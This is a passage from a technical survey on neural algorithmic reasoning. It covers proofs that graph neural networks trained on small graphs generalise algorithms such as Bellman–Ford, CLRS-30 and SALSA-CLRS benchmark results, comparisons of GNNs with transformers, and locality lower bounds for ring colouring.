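The proof works by counting non-zero weights. A network can run $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford exactly with $mL + mK + K$ of them, and no network with fewer can fit the training graphs well. For example, every layer of every update module needs at least one non-zero weight to get the distance right on a single edge. The loss includes a penalty of $\eta$ for each non-zero weight, so its lowest possible value is $\eta(mL + mK + K)$. A network whose loss is less than $\eta$ above this minimum therefore has no superfluous weights, and its non-zero weights are arranged as Bellman–Ford requires. Training paths with different edge lengths then determine the values of these weights. For $K = L = m = 2$ the count is ten, the size of the circuit that He and colleagues found.

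If the training graphs contain $M$ reachable nodes in total and the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, every $K$-round distance on every graph has a relative error of at most $M\epsilon$. With $M = 100$, a loss within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees errors of at most 1 per cent. The theorem requires edge lengths to be non-negative and their total to be smaller than the placeholder value for unreached nodes.

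The theorem's weakness is that it relies on penalising the number of non-zero weights, which gradient descent can't minimise directly because a small change to a non-zero weight usually leaves that number the same. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which their theorem does not cover. With this penalty, a two-round network had an average relative error of 0.006 on larger test graphs, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without a penalty.

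The penalty mattered even more when each trained network ran three times in a row to carry out six rounds. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes, the penalised network's error rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0041, while the other network's rose from 0.018 to 0.095.

### Covering the space of inputs

Wittig and colleagues replace the counting argument with one that does not depend on a particular algorithm. It uses two ideas from analysis.

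The first is a limit on steepness. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $B$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le B \cdot d(x, y)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the inputs. For $f(x) = 3x$, the constant is 3. The function $x^2$ has no such constant on the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper.

The second is the covering number, the smallest number of points needed so that every input lies within distance $r$ of at least one of them. With $r = 1$, the five points 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 cover the interval from 0 to 10. No finite number of points covers the whole number line.

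Suppose now that the training inputs cover the space with radius $r$. Let $f^*$ be the algorithm's output, with steepness at most $B^*$, and let $f$ be the network's output, with steepness at most $B$. Any new input $x$ has a training input $x_i$ within distance $r$, so

$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le \underbrace{|f(x) - f(x_i)|}_{\le\, Br} + \underbrace{|f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)|}_{\text{training error}} + \underbrace{|f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|}_{\le\, B^* r}$$

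If $r = 0.1$, $B = 1.5$, $B^* = 1$ and the training error is at most 0.05, the error on any input is at most $0.15 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.3$.

Without a limit on $B$, the network could fit every training example but make large errors between them. Wittig and colleagues therefore add a penalty of $\eta \cdot \max(0, B - B^*)$, which is zero until the network may be steeper than the target. The exact steepness of a network is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound calculated from its weights. In a plain network, this can be the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The theorem also assumes that networks which satisfy this bound can approximate the algorithm as closely as desired.

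The average loss can be small even when one error is large, so the theorem also has to rule this out. To guarantee an error below $\epsilon$ everywhere with $N$ training examples, it requires, among other conditions, a loss below $\epsilon/(3N)$. For $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 1,000 examples, the loss must be below 0.0001.

### How finitely many graphs can cover all of them

A finite set of graphs can come close to every graph if we compare nodes by the messages they receive over a fixed number of rounds and ignore the size of the graphs around them.

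Repeated values don't affect the result of a minimum or maximum aggregator, so a node whose neighbours hold 3 and 7 gets the same result as one whose neighbours hold 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7. Wittig and colleagues therefore measure the distance between neighbourhoods as the Hausdorff distance between sets, which is the smallest $h$ such that every element of each set is within $h$ of some element of the other. The distance between $\{3, 7\}$ and $\{3, 5, 7\}$ is 2, because 5 is 2 away from both 3 and 7.

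If all labels lie between 0 and 10, we can round each one to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and move it by at most 1. These five values form only 31 non-empty sets, so even a node with a million neighbours is within distance 1 of a node with at most five. A similar argument works for mean aggregators, using the proportions of different values instead of sets, and for suitably normalised sums.

The numbers grow quickly with more rounds. After rounding, there are $5 \times 31 = 155$ combinations of a node's own label and its neighbours' labels. In the second round, a node can receive any non-empty set of these combinations, so there are $2^{155} - 1$ possibilities, or about $10^{46}$. Smaller covers may exist, but the general theorem does not construct one, and Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that finding one can require a lot of computation.

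The guarantee also holds only for a fixed number of rounds. A network that has learned $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford gives approximately correct $K$-round distances on graphs of every size, but these differ from the true distances when a shortest path has more than $K$ edges. For the knapsack problem, the number of items must stay bounded, but the weight limit can grow freely.

PageRank is an exception because its error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on graph size. A fixed number of rounds is therefore enough for the full algorithm.

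### Bellman–Ford from K + 1 paths

For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues construct the training set explicitly, and it is tiny. To teach $K$ rounds, they use $K + 1$ paths with $K$ edges each. In each path a single number is equal to a large value $x$, either the starting value of the first node or the length of one edge. The others are 0. For $K = 2$, the training set is:

| Path | Starting value of first node | First edge | Second edge | Correct answer at last node |
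|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 | 0 | $x$ |
| 2 | 0 | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $x$ | $x$ |

In a network without negative weights or biases (added constants), the output along a path with starting value $s$ and edge lengths $w_1$ and $w_2$ has the form $\gamma_0 s + \gamma_1 w_1 + \gamma_2 w_2$. Each training path tests one of the three factors, which must be close to 1 for the network to give the correct answer. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights and biases, scaled differently for different layers, pushes the biases and negative weights towards 0. The output along any path is then close to the path's length, and the minimum aggregator selects the shortest path.

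The theorem states that if the loss is within $\epsilon \le \tfrac12$ of its minimum, then for every node $v$ of every graph with non-negative edge lengths,

$$\big|h_v^{(K)} - d_v^{(K)}\big| \le \epsilon\,\big(d_v^{(K)} + 1\big)$$

where $d_v^{(K)}$ is the correct $K$-round distance. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the network's answer for a distance of 50 can be off by at most 0.51.

This is a smaller training set than that of Nerem and colleagues, and gradient descent can work with the penalty directly. In exchange, the theorem needs enormous constants:

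$$\eta \ge 2K\, e^{m(K^2 + 3K)}, \qquad x \ge 4mKN\eta$$

For two rounds, two-layer modules and three training paths, $\eta$ must be at least 1.9 billion and $x$ at least 93 billion. The exponential arises because the proof must bound products of weights across many layers using only their sum. Wittig and colleagues show that the exponential is unnecessary for a network without biases, and they outline a proof that including every path at two different scales would also remove it.

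A further restriction is that only one number per neighbour may enter each minimum. With several numbers, the aggregator takes the minimum of each separately. These minima can come from different neighbours, and together they might describe a path shorter than any real one. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one specially designed graph to the training set would prevent this.

### Tests on graphs with up to 1,024 nodes

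In their experiments, Wittig and colleagues used $\eta = 0.1$ and $x = 50$, far below the theorem's thresholds, and let 16 numbers enter the first minimum. Their good results therefore do not follow from the theorem as stated. They also added some training graphs, including rescaled copies of the paths and a graph with several routes to the same node.

A trained two-round network was tested on random graphs, stars, complete graphs and other types. Its error was measured as the average of $|h_v - d_v|/(d_v + 1)$, the quantity that the theorem bounds. The error stayed between 0.0030 and 0.0038 for all sizes from 64 to 1,024 nodes, and was about 0.008 on two real citation networks.

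Marking the source node was essential at every size. Without the mark, the score on random graphs was 0.97 at 64 nodes and above 0.96 at 1,024, about as poor as that of a network that always answers 0, which would score close to 1 on long distances. The unmarked network also failed to fit its training set, where its loss was 28.5, compared with 2.1 for the marked network. More data or longer training would not help, because the unmarked network cannot express the task. This also follows from the general theory, since a network that cannot tell two inputs apart can learn only targets that have the same value on both.

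The number of rounds mattered just as much. A two-round network used to predict three rounds of Bellman–Ford had a score of 1.54 on mixed 64-node graphs. Running a two-round network twice, to compute four rounds, gave a score of 0.0040.

The exact form of the penalty mattered less. On the same kind of graphs, the score was 0.0032 with the specially scaled penalty and 0.0061 with an ordinary penalty on the weights' absolute values. With a penalty on squared weights, the results were less stable and averaged 0.034.

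### Why plain sums fall outside the theorem

A plain sum adds up the incoming messages without dividing the total, so it can compute a node's degree. Wittig and colleagues use degree computation to show that their argument cannot cover plain sums when degrees have no upper limit.

In a complete graph with $n$ nodes, every node is connected to every other, so each has degree $n - 1$. Nodes from complete graphs of different sizes therefore differ in degree by at least 1, and if the degree has steepness at most $B$, they must be at least $1/B$ apart. Taking one node from each size gives infinitely many nodes that are all at least $1/B$ from one another, and no finite training set can come close to every one of them.

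This holds for every definition of distance. It shows only that the theorem does not apply to networks with plain sums, not that such networks cannot learn to count. The obstacle disappears if the degree is bounded.

Ordinary PageRank has the same problem. If all scores start at 1 and each node divides its score among its neighbours, the centre of a star with $n$ leaves has a score of $\xi n + 1 - \xi$ after one round, which grows without limit as $n$ increases.

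Averages avoid unlimited growth but don't help compute parity. In a graph with $n$ nodes, marking one more node flips the parity but changes the share of marked nodes by only $1/n$. Parity, as a function of that share, therefore has a steepness of $n$, so no single limit on steepness holds for graphs of all sizes. A penalty on steepness would then push the network away from the correct answer.

### Training on instructions instead of answers

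Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train a network on the instructions that a single node follows, without showing it any graphs. They then run a copy of the trained network at every node of a graph.

In this design, each node holds a string of bits, divided into blocks. An instruction has the form "if this block contains these bits, write those bits". At every step, each node applies all instructions that match, keeps part of the result and sends the rest to its neighbours.

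The aggregator is a sum, which would normally mix up messages from different neighbours. To prevent this, every node writes its message into a separate slot, chosen by its local name. Two neighbours of the same node are at most two steps apart, so names only have to differ within that distance. If no node has more than $D$ neighbours, there are at most $D$ nodes one step away and $D(D-1)$ nodes two steps away, or $D^2$ in total, so $D^2 + 1$ names are enough for a graph of any size.

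In one example, two connected nodes each hold one bit and must compute whether both bits are 1. The first node copies its bit into slot 1, and the second copies its own into slot 2. After they exchange messages, both nodes have both bits, and the instruction "if the slots contain 11, write 1 as the answer" completes the task.

Many small networks train on the list of instructions, each starting from different random weights. The method averages their outputs for each bit, then rounds each average to 1 if it is positive and to 0 otherwise. For infinitely wide networks, neural tangent kernel theory, which describes gradient descent, predicts that the outputs after training follow a normal distribution whose mean depends only on the training data. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that this mean lies on the correct side of 0 for every bit, so the average of enough networks does too.

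Rounding makes the result exact here because it removes a small error before the next step begins. In the networks of Nerem and colleagues, such an error can carry over from one round to the next.

### The theorem for LOCAL algorithms

The main theorem of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues covers any algorithm in the LOCAL model, the model of distributed computing in which named nodes exchange messages in rounds, under these conditions:

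- No node has more than $D$ neighbours, and nodes have local names that differ within two steps.
- The size of each node's state, messages and working memory has a fixed limit.
- The trained networks are infinitely wide, and their number grows polynomially with $D$ and logarithmically with the number of rounds and nodes.

The combined network then learns to execute the algorithm without error, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of training examples grows linearly with the size of states and messages and quadratically with $D$.

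The memory limit rules out the LOCAL strategy of collecting the whole graph at each node, because storing the graph takes more memory as it grows.

Execution is also slow. The LOCAL model doesn't count the time each node spends on its own computation, but the network has to carry out that computation bit by bit. If a Turing machine needs $\tau$ steps for the computation, the network needs $\tau + 4$ steps for each LOCAL round.

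They also wrote instructions for four specific algorithms. Message flooding, which passes a message to every node, works on graphs of any size. Their version of Bellman–Ford gives every node a unique name of $l$ bits, so it can handle at most $2^l - 1$ nodes, or 1,023 for ten bits. The number of steps grows in proportion to

$$n^2\,(lD + l\,d_G + D^2 d_G)$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes and $d_G$ is the graph's diameter. For 100 nodes with $l = 7$, $D = 3$ and $d_G = 10$, this is about 1.8 million before any constant factor. Ordinary Bellman–Ford needs at most 99 rounds.

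Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues had enough computing resources to train networks only for message flooding. Accuracy on all trees with seven nodes rose to 100 per cent as they added networks, and longer messages or higher degrees generally required more networks. The theory requires thousands of networks even for short messages and low degrees.

For the other algorithms, they calculated the output of infinitely wide networks. The output was correct on all 100 random graphs tested for each algorithm, but the graphs had at most seven nodes. These tests confirm that the instructions are correct, but not that training networks of realistic size would be practical.

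### What each proof assumes about training

| | Training data | Assumption about training | Graphs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerem and colleagues | Small graphs with answers | It ends near the minimum of a loss that counts non-zero weights | Any size, $K$ rounds |
| Wittig and colleagues, general theorem | Graphs that cover the input space, with answers | It ends with a small enough loss | Any size, bounded labels, fixed number of rounds |
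| Wittig and colleagues, Bellman–Ford | $K + 1$ paths with answers | It ends near the minimum of a loss that gradient descent can use | Any size, $K$ rounds |
| Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues | Instructions for one node | The networks are infinitely wide and gradient descent takes small steps | Bounded degree, and bounded size if the algorithm needs unique names |

The theorems that use answers give sufficient conditions for generalisation. They do not prove that gradient descent will meet those conditions, a limit that Wittig and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Training could stop at a poor solution, and then the theorems guarantee nothing. But the lowest possible loss is known, so anyone who trains such a network can compare its loss with that minimum. If the loss is close enough and the other conditions hold, the theorems guarantee that the network generalises to untested graphs.

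Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues do prove that gradient descent succeeds, but only for infinitely wide networks. Their network's task is also much easier, because the training data already contain the algorithm. In the other two approaches, the network has to learn the update rule from final answers, although its designers made this substantially easier by choosing the minimum aggregator, the penalty and the training graphs with Bellman–Ford in mind.

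### A global sum, given the instructions

The LOCAL theorem covers the sum of all node labels mod $m$ as well as propagation tasks, provided that someone writes the instructions. In a connected graph with a marked root, breadth-first search can assign every other node a parent one step closer to the root. Each node then waits for its children's results, adds them to its own label mod $m$, and sends the total to its parent.

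On the path A–B–C–D–E, where the labels are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 3, the root is A and $m = 4$, E sends 3 to D, and D sends 3 to C. C adds 1 and gets 4, which is 0 mod 4, so it sends 0 to B. B sends 0 to A, which adds its own label and gets 2. This is correct because the labels sum to 6, which is 2 mod 4. Each node has to store only a remainder, its parent's local name and some information about which messages have arrived, so the memory it needs does not grow with the graph.

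The modular arithmetic takes up very little of the training data. For $m = 4$, it is a table with 16 entries, such as "if the node holds 1 and receives 3, it stores 0". The network only has to reproduce this table. The person who wrote the instructions has already worked out that the nodes should form a tree, that each should send its message only once, and that they should pass on remainders instead of full totals. A network trained only on graphs labelled with their correct remainders has to learn all of this.

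The same procedure would compute the maximum if the 16 entries gave the larger of two numbers instead. The two tasks are about equally hard for a network trained on instructions, so the theorem cannot explain why a network trained on answers might learn one and fail at the other.

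## What benchmarks show, task by task

The proofs cover only a few algorithms, so the evidence for a wider range of tasks comes from benchmarks. The standard one is CLRS-30, named after the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* supplied its thirty algorithms.

### How CLRS-30 works

Twelve of the thirty algorithms in CLRS-30 work on graphs. The others sort and search lists, schedule jobs, match strings, and solve problems in geometry and dynamic programming. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) explains that CLRS-30 turns all of them into graph problems so that one network design can attempt them all. The benchmark connects each node to every other node, and a flag on each edge shows whether it belongs to the original input. Nodes also carry position numbers, which settle ties.

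Training inputs have at most 16 items and test inputs have 64. For breadth-first search, the network predicts a pointer from each node to its parent, the neighbour through which the search reached it. If several neighbours qualify, the parent is the one with the smallest index. The score is the share of correct pointers across all test graphs, so a network that scores 99 per cent makes about two errors in every three graphs.

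CLRS-30 also supplies hints, which researchers can use in training or leave out. The network does not receive them during the test.

### Twenty-four near-perfect tasks and six that lag

Two networks from 2026 have the highest averages. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports 96.64 per cent for its network, and *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports 97.04 per cent for one configuration trained separately on each task. Mohsenvand used no hints, whereas ten of FloydNet's thirty scores come from runs with hints. Without hints, FloydNet averages 94.81 per cent.

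The table groups their results by kind of task and gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Kind of task | Tasks | FloydNet | Mohsenvand | Mohsenvand's lowest score in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search and connectivity | 6 | 98.3 | 93.9 | Depth-first search, 73.0 |
| Shortest paths and spanning trees | 6 | 98.9 | 99.5 | Prim's algorithm, 98.9 |
| Sorting and searching lists | 7 | 96.4 | 99.8 | Binary search, 98.9 |
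| Scheduling | 2 | 93.2 | 94.2 | Task scheduling, 89.0 |
| Dynamic programming | 4 | 89.1 | 91.5 | Optimal search tree, 82.7 |
| Strings and geometry | 5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | Simple string matching, 99.1 |

Mohsenvand's network scores at least 98.8 per cent on 24 tasks. Earlier networks did very poorly on several of these. Triplet-GMPNN, a GNN from 2022, scored 0.5 per cent on quickselect, which finds the item of a given rank in a list, and 49 per cent on heapsort. Mohsenvand's network scores 99.8 per cent on quickselect and 100 per cent on heapsort.

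More training data accounts for part of the progress. FloydNet averaged 90.13 per cent when trained on the fixed set that comes with CLRS-30, and 96.64 per cent when trained on an unlimited supply of freshly generated examples. Its score on one string-matching algorithm rose from 27 to 99 per cent.

The six tasks on which Mohsenvand's network scores lower are depth-first search, strong components, task scheduling and three of the four dynamic programs.

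### Causes of the remaining errors

In depth-first search, the network's errors grow with depth. Mohsenvand measured how far the network's score for the correct parent exceeded its score for the best wrong candidate. This margin was about 15 at the depths that occur in training, but fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 deeper in the search. A negative margin means the network picks the wrong parent. Running the network for more steps in both training and testing raised accuracy only to 87 per cent.

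A second version of the network rebuilds its state at every step from the input and a set of yes-or-no bits, without carrying over any real numbers from the previous step. It also compares node positions directly. This version identified every parent correctly on graphs of 64, 96 and 128 nodes, although it still needed as many steps as there were nodes.

Gaps in the training data lowered accuracy on two other tasks. One was finding the strong components of a directed graph, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. In most errors, the model identified the right component but confused its entry points, the nodes at which edges from other components arrive. Small training graphs rarely contain components with several entry points. When Mohsenvand trained the second version on graphs with many such components, its accuracy rose from 90.0 to 98.2 per cent.

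In task scheduling, the network had learned to answer "yes" whenever a deadline was large, which was correct for every training input. Dividing each deadline by the size of the input raised accuracy from 89.0 to 99.3 per cent.

The optimal search tree task, which uses dynamic programming, was harder to repair. Its recurrence is only two lines long, but gradient descent did not find it when trained on final answers. An exhaustive search through a small set of programs found it using 200 training inputs. Mohsenvand had designed that set of programs with the solution in mind, so the experiment shows only that such a network could run the right program if training found it.

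The tasks on which models do worse therefore fall into two groups. For strong components and task scheduling, the training inputs were too small to determine which rule to learn. Depth-first search and dynamic programming rely on long chains of intermediate results that the final answer does not reveal.

FloydNet's results with hints fit this account. Hints improved five of its six lowest scores:

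| Task | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal search tree | 74.5 | 82.9 |
| Depth-first search | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| Quickselect | 80.3 | 52.6 |
| Maximum subarray | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Matrix chain order | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Longest common subsequence | 86.1 | 95.7 |

On other tasks, hints often lowered accuracy. It fell from 94.5 to 24.7 per cent on binary search, and from 96.2 to 64.2 per cent on Floyd–Warshall, which finds shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. However, predicting hints takes a lot of memory, so Yu and colleagues gave the networks with hints only 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 for the others. The smaller number of layers may explain some of the drop.

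### Why the top scores do not measure local message passing

Both leading networks keep a state for every pair of nodes and update it through a third node. FloydNet, for example, updates the state of the pair $(i, k)$ by combining the states of $(i, j)$ and $(j, k)$ for every possible $j$. Any two nodes can therefore influence each other from the first layer, however far apart they are in the input graph. But the number of combinations per layer grows with the cube of the number of nodes, from about 262,000 for 64 nodes to 4.1 billion for 1,600.

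CLRS-30 is also easier for networks that keep only node states because its complete graphs let any two nodes exchange messages in one round. A good score shows that a network can learn the algorithm under these conditions, but not that it could do so with messages only between neighbours in the input graph.

Mohsenvand measured how much the pair states contribute by replacing them with one state per node. Average accuracy fell from 98.44 to 76.76 per cent, but the loss was very uneven:

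| | Tasks | Node states | Pair states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, shortest paths from one source, sorting, searching, activity selection | 12 | Within half a point of pair states | |
| All-pairs shortest paths, depth-first search, spanning trees, dynamic programming, strings, geometry and others | 18 | 61.31 | 97.40 |

This comparison uses only one training run, and the pair-state network had some of its arithmetic built in. The pattern is still plausible, because each node has to store only one distance for shortest paths from a single source, but a distance to every other node for all pairs. As the graph grows, a state of fixed size can't hold them all.

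Older message-passing networks also score far below the leaders. Yu and colleagues list 80.04 per cent for Triplet-GMPNN and 82.89 for G-ForgetNet, a GNN from 2024. Triplet-GMPNN is an imperfect example of node-to-node message passing because it also forms messages from groups of three nodes. *GraphIR* (2026) reports 89.21 per cent for a design found by a search guided by a language model. The search optimised accuracy on depth-first search alone, but the design also did well on most of the other tasks.

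Published scores for the same network can differ. Yu and colleagues report 100 per cent for Triplet-GMPNN on depth-first search, while *GraphIR* reports 47.79 per cent on the same task and an overall average of 75.98. Small differences between averages from separate papers therefore mean little.

### Larger graphs and longer paths

CLRS-30 tests networks on larger graphs than they saw in training, but hardly on longer paths. In its Bellman–Ford test, the longest correct paths have 4 to 7 edges. Mohsenvand's network scored 99.67 per cent on that test, but on a map of 250 towns, the farthest 63 roads from the source, three trained copies predicted the correct parent for only 58, 27 and 137 towns. All their errors were at least 27 roads from the source, while no path in training could have had more than 15. The version that rebuilds its state from bits predicted all 250 parents correctly, but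 it used a fixed rule for addition.

SALSA-CLRS is a better test of local message passing. Minder and colleagues chose six problems that suit communication between neighbours, and they send messages only along the edges of the input graph. Four come from CLRS-30: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and spanning trees. The other two come from distributed computing:

- Maximal independent set: choose nodes so that no two are neighbours and no further node can join. The algorithm uses random numbers, which the network receives as part of its input.
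- Eccentricity: find the distance from a given node to the node farthest from it.

The training graphs are random graphs with at most 16 nodes. The test graphs have up to 1,600 nodes and come in three types: random graphs with barely enough edges to stay connected; small-world graphs, which are mostly regular but have some random shortcuts; and planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. *GraphBench* (2025) has since added large datasets for seven classical graph problems.

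The table shows results for the Pointer Graph Network trained without hints. This model was often the best of the three GNNs that Minder and colleagues tested. Scores are percentages of correct nodes, except for independent sets, which use a related measure (F1), and eccentricity, which has one answer per graph.

| Task | Random, 16 nodes | Random, 1,600 | Small-world, 1,600 | Planar, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
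| Breadth-first search | 100.0 | 98.9 | 80.6 | 40.3 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 99.6 | 92.2 | 72.5 | 51.0 |
| Spanning tree | 97.3 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Independent set | 99.6 | 97.3 | 86.1 | 98.6 |
| Eccentricity | 100.0 | 64.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Depth-first search | 74.2 | 25.8 | 21.3 | 35.4 |

A network that seems to have almost solved breadth-first search on random graphs gets most nodes wrong on planar graphs of the same size. Longer distances are a likely reason, because these planar graphs lack the long-range shortcuts that keep distances short in random graphs. Accuracy on the independent-set task stayed high on planar graphs, which fits this explanation because nodes in that task mostly compare numbers with their neighbours.

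High node accuracy can be misleading. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), a Pointer Graph Network labelled 98.5 per cent of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on graphs of 1,600 nodes. It averaged 24 errors per graph and got no graph entirely right.

Hints did not reliably help on sparse graphs either. Yu and colleagues list results for random graphs with 160 nodes, where hints lowered the Pointer Graph Network's accuracy on Dijkstra's algorithm from 97.2 to 92.0 per cent and another GNN's from 76.0 to 25.0 per cent. FloydNet reached 99.3 per cent on this task without hints, and 97.6 per cent on spanning trees, where the best of the GNNs scored 84.6 per cent.

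### Restricting the network to a finite set of states

To stop small errors from building up over many rounds, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova allow each node and edge only a fixed, finite set of states. Each round works as follows:

1. Every node compares the available messages, including one from itself, and selects exactly one.
2. A small neural network computes the node's new state from its old state and the selected message.
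3. A final step replaces the result with one of the permitted states.

Quantities such as edge lengths do not fit into a finite set, so the network stores them separately. They affect only which message a node selects, by breaking ties between otherwise equally important messages. The network can change these numbers only through fixed operations, such as adding 1 or sending a number along an edge and adding it to another. To run Dijkstra's algorithm, it has to learn when to add two numbers, but the addition itself is built in.

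Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this network with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes. It solved all six SALSA-CLRS problems correctly on every test graph, up to 1,600 nodes. When they removed the restriction to finite states, the network did no better than ordinary GNNs.

The design also makes it possible to prove a trained network correct. A new state depends only on an old state and one message, and there are finitely many of each, so a person or program can check every combination. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this for their trained networks, which guarantees correct results on graphs of any size.

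This result resembles the theorem of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues, since both methods train on the algorithm's individual steps and keep small errors from carrying over to the next step. Here, too, training supplied much of the solution, because the network received the correct current states at every step and had to predict the next ones. The true algorithm also determined how many steps the network ran. The network had an extra node connected to all the others, so its communication was not purely local. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* adapts the design to sorting. It represents the list as a chain of nodes and uses a similar extra node for global messages.

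Without hints, training became much harder. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried only breadth-first search and never achieved a perfect validation score. Mohsenvand cites this network as getting 79 per cent of nodes correct on 64-node graphs without hints. Ordinary GNNs exceed 99 per cent on breadth-first search without hints, even on random graphs with 80 nodes, so the task is not the problem.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova examined what the networks had learned instead. A network with $k$ node states tended to use them to record distance from the source, with one state for nodes one step away, another for those two steps away, and so on. This worked up to distance $k$ and failed beyond it. The general solution needs only two states, reached and unreached. They therefore recommend looking for networks with perfect validation scores and as few states as possible, because a small enough network has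 too few states for a rule that works only at short distances.

### GNNs compared with transformers

Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, found that GNNs did better than transformers at computing a node's degree and checking for cycles, while transformers did better on connectivity. The degree and connectivity results fit the two designs. A GNN can compute a node's degree in one round of message passing. Connectivity can depend on edges that are far apart, and a transformer can process these together in a single layer.

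The advantage on connectivity does not extend to every related task. CLRS-30 includes finding bridges, the edges whose removal would disconnect part of a graph. Yu and colleagues list scores on this task of 37.9 per cent for a transformer adapted to graphs and 97.7 per cent for Triplet-GMPNN. For articulation points, the nodes whose removal would have the same effect, the scores were 34.2 and 91.0 per cent. Over all thirty tasks, the transformer averaged 66.2 per cent and Triplet-GMPNN 80.0 per cent. The networks also differ in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to the transformer design alone.

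The strongest large language models, which are also transformers, now do far better. In November 2026, Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra eight CLRS-30 tasks as text, with eight inputs per task at each of two sizes. Without tools, it answered all 64 questions correctly at 16 items and 63 of 64 at 64 items. On the larger graph problems, it wrote between 3,759 and 23,575 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, so it could work through the algorithm in writing, with many more steps than a single pass through its layers allows. Mohsenvand's own network takes 90 milliseconds per answer on a laptop.

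### No task requires a remainder over the whole graph

None of the tasks in CLRS-30 or SALSA-CLRS is to compute the remainder of a global sum, such as the parity of a count over a whole graph. Eccentricity is the closest in form, because it has one answer per graph that can depend on distant nodes. But that answer is a maximum, which nodes can find by repeating a local rule.

Some algorithms involve counting, such as string matching, which requires a running count of matching characters. Mohsenvand's version with yes-or-no bits failed at this because it passes along comparisons and cannot store a count. When a fixed program supplied the count, the network was exact in all six runs. This is evidence that counting can be a separate obstacle even for a network that handles comparisons perfectly, but the count in this task runs along a string and involves no remainder.

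Adding parity to CLRS-30 in its present format would not show whether local message passing can learn it. The complete graph would let every node send its bit directly to every other, and the network could use the position numbers to tell nodes apart. A local network on an ordinary graph may have neither advantage.

Scores for individual nodes are also a poor guide to how well a network would compute parity. Suppose a network reads each of 64 bits correctly with a probability of 99 per cent, and its errors are independent. Because any odd number of errors flips the result, the probability of getting the parity right is

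$$\tfrac12\big(1 + (1 - 2 \times 0.01)^{64}\big) \approx 0.64$$

With 1,600 bits and the same accuracy per bit, the network would do no better than guessing.

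## Distance and bandwidth: how far and how much information can travel

On ordinary graphs, unlike the complete graphs of CLRS-30, the receptive field strictly limits what a network can compute. If the answer at one node depends on a label $r$ steps away, a network with fewer than $r$ rounds can't always be right. In *Reachability is not enough*, Bianchi (2026) proves a general version of this bound and notes that parallel branches do not enlarge the receptive field.

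Parity depends on every node, so a node needs at least as many rounds as its distance to the farthest node. The first node of a path with 1,000 nodes needs 999 rounds. A readout avoids this bound by combining all node states in one step, so the discussion below covers networks that must produce the answer at the nodes themselves.

### Three colours are quick and two are slow

Colouring a ring shows how much distance can matter even when nodes have unique names, unlimited messages and unlimited computing power. Each node must get a colour different from those of its two neighbours.

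Colouring a ring with three colours takes very few rounds. A method by Cole and Vishkin assumes that all nodes agree on a direction around the ring, and uses each node's name, written in binary, as its starting colour. In each round, every node compares its colour with the next node's and finds the first position, counting from 0 on the right, where the two differ. Its new colour is that position paired with its own bit there. For example, a node with colour 0110 whose next neighbour has 0100 finds the difference at position 1, where its own bit is 1, so its new colour is (1, 1). Two neighbours can't get the same new colour, because they would then have the same bit at a position where their bits differ.

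The number of possible colours falls very fast this way. With 64-bit names, it is 128 after one round, 14 after two, 8 after three and 6 after four. Three more rounds reduce it to 3. In each of them, the nodes of one colour switch to a remaining colour that their neighbours do not use. Seven rounds are therefore enough for a ring with up to $2^{64}$ nodes.

The number of rounds grows with $\log^* n$, the number of times you must take the base-2 logarithm of $n$ before the result is at most 1. For $n = 65{,}536$, $\log^* n$ is 4, because the successive logarithms are 16, 4, 2 and 1. *Exact bounds for distributed graph colouring* (2015) gives an upper limit of $\log^* n + 6$ rounds and notes that $\log^* n$ is at most 5 for all $n$ below $10^{19728}$.

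Nathan Linial proved in *Locality in Distributed Graph Algorithms* that this slight growth is unavoidable. *Linial's Lower Bound Made Easy* (Laurinharju and Suomela, 2014) gives a short proof that three-colouring takes at least $\tfrac12\log^* n - 1$ rounds. *Polynomial Lower Bound for Distributed Graph Coloring in a Weak LOCAL Model* (2016) describes Linial's original idea, which was to build a second graph from the possible views, where a view is everything a node could have learned after $r$ rounds. Two views are neighbours if they could belong to neighbouring nodes of the ring. An $r$-round algorithm assigns a colour to each view, so it needs as many colours as this second graph does.

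With two colours, the colour of one node determines all the others, because nodes at an even distance from it must have the same colour and nodes at an odd distance must have the other. Colouring a node therefore requires the parity of its distance from a fixed node, which it cannot compute from its surroundings.

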